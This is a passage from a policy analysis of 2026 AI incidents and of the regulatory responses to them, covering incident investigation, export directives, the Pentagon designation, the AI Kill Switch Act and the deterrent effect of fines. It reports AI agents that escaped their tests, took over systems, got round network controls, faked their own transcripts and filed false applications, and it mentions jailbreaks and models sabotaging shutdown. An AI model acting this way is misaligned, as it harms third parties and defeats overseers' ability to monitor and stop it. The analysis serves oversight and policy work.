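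Speed is another difficulty. An NTSB investigation often takes more than a year, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the breach. A body that investigates AI incidents would need to publish interim findings within weeks, as the NTSB does with its preliminary reports.

AI incidents should be easier to investigate than fatal plane crashes in one respect, because an investigator can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. This requires the developer to keep a working copy of the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model after the breach, which was a sensible way to contain it, so an investigator would need a legal right to have the model unlocked in a secure laboratory.

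*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same "security-critical" class as aviation and civil nuclear power, and argues for mandatory incident procedures on national security grounds. But its scheme begins after deployment, so a law drafted that way could easily miss a breach during a test of a mostly unreleased system.

### GovAI's proposals and the objections

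GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers could reasonably object to the cost and the risk of leaks. If investigating each of the 80 cases in California's complaint took as much computing as METR and Redwood used, the computing would cost $32 million, more than three times the annual budget of the federal centre that tests AI models. The developer could easily pay, but there are too few qualified people to investigate every case properly. It would be enough to require an outside investigation when an agent reaches someone else's system without permission or gains administrator-level control of one of the developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents had met the second condition before the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI found on 5 July that they had taken over the internal service that supplied their software.

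GovAI also wants better ways to trace agents to their developers. If the agents' network traffic had carried a mark, Hugging Face might have traced them to OpenAI on the first day. But a hacking agent could remove or forge the mark, much as these agents faked entries in their transcripts. To prevent that, the developer would have to add the mark at a gateway the agent can't control, but in July the agents got round OpenAI's network controls. Marks would therefore help most with agents that end up in other people's systems without trying to hide.

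The case for requiring developers to preserve data is stronger. Storage is a weak objection because text takes up little room. If 50,000 agents each produced five million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, at about four bytes per token, the complete log would fill one terabyte, about as much as a good laptop holds. Copies of model weights and virtual machines are far larger, so a law could require developers to keep those only after an alert. Privacy is a better objection where customers' data are involved, but that was not an issue in OpenAI's internal tests.

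Finally, GovAI proposes that developers write plans to fix what failed, and that officials check that developers follow them. The AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents to cover "possible corrective measures", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A Commission spokesman, commenting on OpenAI's report on the German wiki, said developers must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they intend to take (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

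The main risk of official follow-up is locking in a poor remedy. Officials may know less than the developer's engineers, and a safeguard that looked right in August may be useless against the next model. A developer should therefore be free to replace a promised measure if it explains why and shows that the new one works at least as well. Safeguards can be checked by letting an agent try to escape in a controlled test and measuring how long the system takes to stop it. If California's account of 20 September is right, such a test would have exposed the missing automatic stop before a real escape did.

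## Ordering a model withdrawn and withholding government contracts

A developer can take weeks to fix a fault and show that the fix works, and officials may want the model off the market in the meantime. American and European authorities have three legal ways to stop or narrow a release, and a bill in Congress would add a fourth.

| Route | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | How the developer can appeal |
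|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on model access | The Commerce Department | Its own judgement of a national security risk, which it need not publish | Within hours | To the department; courts hear only limited claims |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Grounds for thinking a restriction necessary and appropriate, usually after evaluating the model | Weeks, unless the case is urgent | To the EU's General Court |
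| Court injunction | A judge, at the request of a government or an injured party | Evidence that the developer can normally contest | Days for a temporary order, often months for a lasting one | To a higher court |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a "covered incident" has occurred | As soon as the developer can practicably comply | To the secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days |

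Export controls are the fastest route because the Commerce Department can impose them without anyone else's consent. Its export bureau, BIS, can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for a particular export, according to Harvard Law Review's blog. The company can apply for the licence or ask the department to reconsider. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so courts can review little beyond whether the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

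The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond first, and it can accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead. If the developer goes to court, the restriction stays in force unless the judges suspend it. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet.

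An injunction can be more precise, because a judge can order a particular safeguard and leave the model on sale. California is seeking such an order in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. An American judge would normally want proof of likely harm that money could not repair before taking a model off the market ahead of a trial, and suspicion about what a future user might do would rarely be enough.

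### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Anthropic had considered a Mythos model too dangerous for the public and given it to only a few dozen organisations, under Project Glasswing. Fable came with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a smaller group.

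Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model to any destination or make it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it didn't, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

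The legal basis was questionable on at least two points. Lutnick relied on a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence, and wrote that officials feared such users in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This is odd, according to Harvard Law Review's blog, because the rule concerns a defined set of users, while the letter covered every foreigner in the world. It is also unclear whether letting somebody use a model is an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user receives only the answers. For much the same reason, BIS used to say that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

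On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before it controls an "emerging technology" (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026; Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

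No court has settled these questions. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but Mondaq reports that Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government.

### Why every user lost access

American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The directive therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

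To shut out only these people, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. An internet address gives a rough location and a payment card identifies who pays, but neither establishes citizenship. A passport check wouldn't have been enough, since export law treats foreigners with permanent residence in the United States as Americans. Business customers made the problem harder because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, a company's sales software or coding tools can automatically send requests to the model on behalf of staff Anthropic never deals with.

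Anthropic had 90 minutes to act and faced the threat of prosecution, so it turned both models off for everybody. A deadline of a few days might have let it keep serving American agencies and companies that could vouch for their users, which is roughly what it did from 26 June. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about nationality, according to Mondaq. A similar directive could then affect fewer people, but users would have to hand over more personal data.

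### How serious the flaw was

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon, which the government described only as a trusted partner, had found what officials considered a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards that unlocked Mythos-level abilities. If the officials were right, anyone with an account could use hacking abilities that Anthropic had kept from the public in April, which would be a good reason to act within hours.

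Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, even though the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch.

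Anthropic had a commercial interest in its claim about GPT-5.5, but an independent tester could easily check it by giving both models the same codebase and comparing the results. The government does not appear to have published such a comparison, or any other technical evaluation. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the directive and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*. If this account is accurate, an immediate worldwide shutdown is hard to justify.

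The officials may have been right to worry. CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent in 2025 showed that a flaw can look useless until somebody combines it with another, and Anthropic did add new restrictions before Fable returned. But Anthropic is right that narrow jailbreaks affect every model on the market. If one were enough for a recall, every model would have to be withdrawn. Officials needed a standard for how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, and they had none. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun working on one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

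### The terms of the models' return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mostly about who was using the models, since it could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

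Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide from the next day, with requests that the safeguards block going to an older model. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commitments that Lutnick set out in his letter. Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them;
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models;
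- tell the government about any malicious activity.

Nobody outside the talks knows what the protocols contain, or whether Anthropic needs the government's agreement before it releases another model. Lutnick wrote on X that he had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA. Yet the president's order of 2 June had expressly avoided requiring government approval. It is also unclear how soon Anthropic must report malicious activity, or whether its promise to report it covers anything besides misuse by customers. That promise might not cover the false visa applications that one of Anthropic's models filed in August.

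Lutnick wrote that neither model needed an export licence any longer, but the lawyers Slaughter and May interviewed say restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. Anthropic may have chosen to keep them, or they may be part of an unpublished understanding.

Commerce could impose the controls again. In his earlier letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

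### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

While Fable was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. Nobody has reported a licence requirement or a formal order, but OpenAI had just seen the government take its main competitor's best product off the market, so it had good reason to cooperate.

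Sam Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to the rest of the arrangement. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, according to Reuters. OpenAI also said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

Somebody has to choose which customers get access first in any staged release, and Anthropic had done so itself in April. A decent argument for involving the government is that it may know which power companies and hospitals most need to fix their systems before hackers get the same tools. But early access is also worth money, because a bank or security company on the approved list gets weeks with a better model than its competitors have, and officials could use the list to reward their friends. The government could answer much of Altman's objection by publishing its criteria, letting any organisation apply and giving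 reasons for refusals.

The request caused less disruption than the directive because customers had not yet built GPT-5.6 into their work. But it covered only outside customers, and limiting who may buy a model cannot prevent accidents during the developer's own tests. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for instance, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol during tests at OpenAI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two restrictions

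A government can also pressure a developer as its customer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of the company's court petition, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

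After the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and banned contractors from using them in defence work.

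Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, that would have been only about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The ban on contractors has a much wider effect. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But Anthropic has a reason to give a high estimate because it is suing, and its total revenue grew very quickly in the same months.

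The Pentagon's best argument is that it is for Congress and the courts to decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and that a supplier that adds its own rules could leave soldiers with a tool that won't work during an operation. Anthropic replies that it stated its limits openly. The Pentagon could have bought another model, and it is hard to call a supplier a saboteur when it announces its terms in advance. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in October, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

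### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August because the statute applies only where there is a risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). She said officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

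The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the Pentagon's version after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her words and Lin's are quoted in an ABC News report that the website Formosa Deportiva reposted.

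The two rulings can both stand because they rest on different statutes, so the ban remains in force for defence work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. It doesn't extend to the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

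### Whether the pressure served safety

The Pentagon used its position as a buyer to press a developer to loosen its restrictions. If Anthropic's petition is accurate, this worked during the negotiations, since the company gave up every limit but two. The designation then punished the company for keeping those two. Other developers could reasonably conclude that the safest commercial policy is to place no restrictions of their own on the models they offer the armed forces.

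The Pentagon would answer that reliability is part of safety. This is true of military systems, where a model that stops cooperating halfway through an evacuation could cost lives. But the department could have dealt with this risk by testing Claude on the tasks it needed, or by ending the contract. It is much harder to see how the wider ban on contractors made anyone safer. The one plausible justification is that a contractor's copy of Claude would refuse the same tasks, but this supports restricting particular systems better than banning the company's products throughout defence work.

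An agency could instead use procurement to promote safety, by refusing to buy a model unless the developer reports incidents within a few days, lets outside testers see its internal records and shows that it can stop a runaway agent. Developers want the contracts, and a court has now confirmed that the government has wide discretion over its suppliers. But for now, developers have more reason to fear losing defence work for restricting how their models are used than for a poor safety record.

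The three actions of 2026 compare as follows:

| Action | Speed | Precision | Legality | Cost to users | Lasting safety change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About 90 minutes | Poor: meant for foreigners, it stopped everyone | No court has ruled on it | High: customers worldwide lost working tools for more than two weeks | Some: new restrictions on the model and three vague promises |
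| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Before public launch | Better: it delayed a release and left existing products alone | Needs no special power while the developer agrees | Low: a delay for most customers | None that either side has announced |
| Pentagon designation | Four days from announcement to formal decision; up to 180 days for removal | Poor: it covers contractors as well as the Pentagon | One designation stands; a court struck down the other | High for defence contractors that relied on Claude | None; it penalised a developer's own limits |

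The directive is the only one of the three that clearly changed a model's safeguards. But Anthropic could probably have made the same changes in a week or two with Fable still running, perhaps with its coding abilities temporarily limited. A European restriction would be slower but easier to apply precisely, because developers can block users by location far more easily than by nationality.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

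Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to use that ability. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the developer to slow a model down or suspend a group of accounts.

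A developer that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, on site if necessary, and the secretary would report to Congress. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The order would stay in force throughout, and defying it could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

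The bill's sponsors say the secretary could shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But under the bill's text, the secretary can use the emergency power only after a covered incident has occurred. These incidents include a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. A user who jailbreaks a model has probably not caused any of these, so the bill would not have authorised the June directive.

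The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the definitions exclude structured testing, which is what OpenAI was doing. Agents running on another company's servers have arguably left the test, but most of these agents used a research model that OpenAI had never sold. The bill applies to technology that a company offers to outsiders and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read strictly, this revenue test might also exempt a brand-new model. The definition of an incident could also be too broad, since "pursuing a goal that nobody intended" could describe a customer-service bot that starts recommending a competitor. The secretary could adjust the definitions of covered companies and models every year, but Congress would have to amend the definition of an incident.

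According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power in time and expects companies to do no more than the legal minimum. He is partly right about timing. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended, and no official could have halted something nobody had noticed. But officials can act quickly once they know about a problem, as they did in June. His worry that companies will do only the legal minimum is weaker. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when there was no federal minimum, so competition alone doesn't seem to keep standards high.

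The bill has not passed, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the sponsors reintroduce it.

### Emergency discretion or a published process

Officials sometimes have to act before they can prove their case. A serious jailbreak can spread across the internet in an evening, and publishing the evidence for an order would teach more people how to use the jailbreak. Some of the evidence may come from spies. Legislators also can't list every danger in advance, as the gaps in the Kill Switch Act show. These are good arguments for letting somebody stop a model at short notice.

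They are much weaker as arguments for keeping it stopped for two and a half weeks without giving detailed reasons. The Cato Institute warns that a president could remove a model from the market because its answers seemed too "woke", and then call it a security risk. It also reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cooperation is a worrying test, since a company can run a safe model and still refuse a request, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Cato overstates its case when it claims that companies cannot go to court, because Legion has sued over the directive, though a judge can do little with an order that gives no reasons.

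Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a statute could still let officials stop a model at once, provided they give the developer written reasons within two days, in secret if necessary, and try the narrowest measure that would work. CAISI would test the alleged flaw, and the order would expire after 14 days unless a judge with access to the classified evidence renewed it. Under those rules, Anthropic would have had the government's reasons by 14 June. The order would have lapsed on 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax it, unless officials had convinced a judge that the flaw was serious enough to justify renewal.

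The Pentagon case suggests that Congress would also need to specify that a shutdown order lapses automatically when officials miss a required step. The procurement statute already provides for notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth cited an urgent national security interest and acted without them. According to Anthropic's petition, the appeals court treated the procedural failures as harmless because hearing from the company would not have changed his decision. If judges took the same view of a shutdown statute, officials could ignore most of its safeguards.

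## Setting penalties that matter to very large companies

Few breaches of a safety law justify taking a model off the market. When a developer reports an incident late or skips a test that its own framework requires, the usual penalty is a fine. Most fines under current law are too small to noticeably affect the largest developers' finances.

### When a fine deters

Economists describe deterrence with a simple condition. A company that weighs only money will obey a rule if

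*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that the company will have to pay a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If a breach saves $10 million and one offender in five pays, the fine has to exceed $50 million.

A regulator must discover the breach, decide to act and then win in court, so *p* is often lower than it looks. If each step has a 50% chance of success, *p* is 12.5%. A company can lower *p* further by withholding evidence. California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigators, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI says it has dealt with them constructively.

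A developer's gain from cutting safety testing is hard to estimate. Suppose it cuts a month of testing to launch a model sooner. Its gain is the profit it makes minus the profit it would have made by waiting, and nobody can observe the second figure. The old model would have kept selling, so the gain may be much less than a month's profit from the new one. It could also be much more, if a head start wins customers who stay for years. The company's forecasts are the best evidence, but a regulator may never see them.

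Many breaches save far less than that. A developer that leaves a chapter out of its safety framework saves perhaps a few weeks of staff time, and even a small fine can outweigh that saving.

### The maximum fines in four laws

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it | In force by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
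| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The state attorney general | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The state attorney general | No, from 1 January 2027, with audits a year later |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

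California, New York and Illinois fine only large frontier developers, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. The American figures come from the statutes, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois dates.

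Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first send the developer preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The percentage applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, so Google could not shrink a fine by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

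None of the state penalty sections specifies how to count violations. If a developer leaves a required report unpublished for 100 days, a court could find one violation or a hundred, and the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be either $1 million or $100 million. In New York and Illinois, it is also unclear whether ten breaches in a single lawsuit would count as ten first violations, for a maximum of $10 million, or as one first violation and nine later ones, for a maximum of $28 million.

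Earlier versions of both laws were tougher. California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million to bring its law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's original version, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422*, also let the attorney general seek an injunction, but the current penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

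SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The training run in the worked example used about 347 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $694 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be about $69 million.

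Private citizens cannot sue for these fines in any of the three states, though SB 53 lets employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for raising concerns, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Otherwise, enforcement depends on whether one elected official in each state has the staff and the inclination to bring a case.

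No authority appears to have imposed a fine under any of the four laws by early December 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI lists the unfair competition law but not SB 53. The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is only $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted eighty losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million users who had each read a misleading safety promise.

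Small fines per violation can add up to a large penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set $1,250 per violation and counted the company's communications one by one. A legislature that wants a fine to matter should therefore define a violation as carefully as it sets the amount.

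California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state objects to, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Taking the profits avoids having to guess the right fine in advance, though someone still has to calculate them. By itself, this would deter too little, because a company that loses its gain only half the time still comes out ahead on average.

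### What the fines would mean for Anthropic

At an annual revenue run rate of $65 billion, slightly below its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be $1.95 billion.

Now assume that delaying a release by a month would cost $540 million in profit. That is a tenth of a month's revenue at the same run rate, in line with the 10% margin Financial Express gives for the first half of 2026 on the company's adjusted measure, which leaves out some costs. The figure may be somewhat high, because Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports second-quarter operating income of $974 million, or about $325 million a month.

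The European fine then deters a violation if *p* exceeds 540 ÷ 1,950, or about 28%. With a gain of $325 million, *p* would only have to exceed about 17%. Under SB 53, the fine for a single violation could not outweigh either gain, even if Anthropic were certain to pay it.

But the AI Act applies its percentage to the preceding financial year, not to a run rate. This makes a surprising difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic:

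| Revenue used | 3% of it | Chance of penalty needed to deter a $540 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, audited: $4.585 billion | $138 million | None is high enough |
| 2026, estimated: $49.9 billion | $1.50 billion | 36% |
| Run rate of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 28% |

The estimate for 2026 is the sum of $16.3 billion for the first half, $16.8 billion for the third quarter and an assumed $16.8 billion for the fourth. The third-quarter figure was reported by Business Insider, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*. No audited figure for the year exists yet.

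In the first row, the fine reflects Anthropic's size in 2025, while the gain reflects its much larger size now. The act does not specify whether the "preceding" year is the one before the breach or the one before the decision. In competition cases the EU normally uses the year before the decision, and the Commission will probably do the same here. If so, delaying a decision from December 2026 to January 2027 would raise Anthropic's maximum fine roughly elevenfold. A simple fix would be to base the maximum on last year's turnover or that of the most recent four quarters, whichever is higher.

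### Sixteen years to collect a fine

The EU's case against Google over its shopping service shows how long enforcement can take. Google began favouring its own price-comparison results in Germany and Britain in 2008. The Commission opened an investigation in 2010 and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. Google covered the fine with bank guarantees while it appealed, lost its last appeal in September 2024 and then paid about $3 billion, including interest.

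The fine was about 3% of the 2016 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, the same percentage as the AI Act's maximum fine. By the time Google paid, it equaled about three days of Alphabet's revenue.

Delay also weakens deterrence in the formula. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $1.95 billion fine that arrives nine years after the breach, as the decision against Google did, is worth about $827 million at the time of the breach. To deter the $540 million gain, the chance of a penalty must then be 65% instead of 28%. Interest during an appeal makes up for some of the delay after the decision, but not for the years before it.

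AI safety cases need not take this long. The Commission had to show how Google's conduct affected whole markets, but proving that a developer failed to publish a report is much easier. Facebook gave the Commission misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp in 2014 and was fined €110 million less than three years later, which is a closer parallel to the AI Act's fines for misleading answers. But even in three years, a frontier AI developer may replace the model several times.

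California has moved faster so far. It subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued in mid-November, four months after the breach. But OpenAI can contest the case and then appeal, so payment could still be years away.

It may be cheaper to raise the probability of a penalty (*p*) than its size (*F*). Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, including any shortfall from earlier years, so the responsible agency will not depend on the general budget. Penalties won by the attorney general go into a fund associated with that office, which gives the state more money to pursue cases but also a financial reason to bring weak ones.

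### Pressures that the formula leaves out

A company's managers may care about more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause despite this structure, but a model of the company that considers only money is still incomplete.

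Customers can also punish a developer. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $10 million over the year to September, according to IBTimes UK. If one of them left over a safety failure, Anthropic would lose annual revenue worth at least ten times SB 53's maximum fine. Whether customers do leave for this reason is much less certain. Businesses mostly want a model that works, and a breach of somebody else's systems may not bother them much.

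Investors reacted sharply to bad financial news. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of an investor event, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). That drop of roughly $500 billion is more than 250 times the $1.95 billion fine. But the company had disclosed the false police tip and the visa applications earlier in October and still completed a record share sale in November. It might have raised more without those incidents, but they did not deter most buyers.

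Investor lawsuits may be a stronger threat. Buyers in a public offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If such a statement about safety were exposed and the shares fell by 10%, buyers in Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering could claim up to about $8.1 billion, less any part of the fall that had other causes. So a developer has good financial reasons to describe safety more carefully in a prospectus than in the framework it publishes for California. However, these lawsuits protect people who lost money on shares, and a developer could still cause a harm that its prospectus had accurately warned about.

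Staff have influence because few people have their skills, but they don't always use it to push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Employees who own shares also lose money when a launch is delayed.

Insurers could act as private regulators by charging careless developers more. They do this with factories and ships, where they have decades of claims data. They have very little experience of rogue agents, so their premiums may reflect their own uncertainty more than a developer's precautions. Insurance can also weaken a penalty by paying it on the developer's behalf. California bars insurers from covering penalties in unfair competition cases that the attorney general brings, so OpenAI would have to pay any such penalty itself.

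### Percentages of turnover

A fine based on turnover remains significant as a company grows, unlike a flat $1 million fine. But turnover doesn't reflect how serious the breach was or how much the company gained from it. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was just over $400 billion, most of it from advertising, so its maximum fine under Article 101 would be nearly 90 times Anthropic's for the same conduct. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, which should narrow the gap. A fine set as a percentage of computing spending, as in SB 1047, would track the risky activity more closely, but it would give developers a reason to understate that spending.

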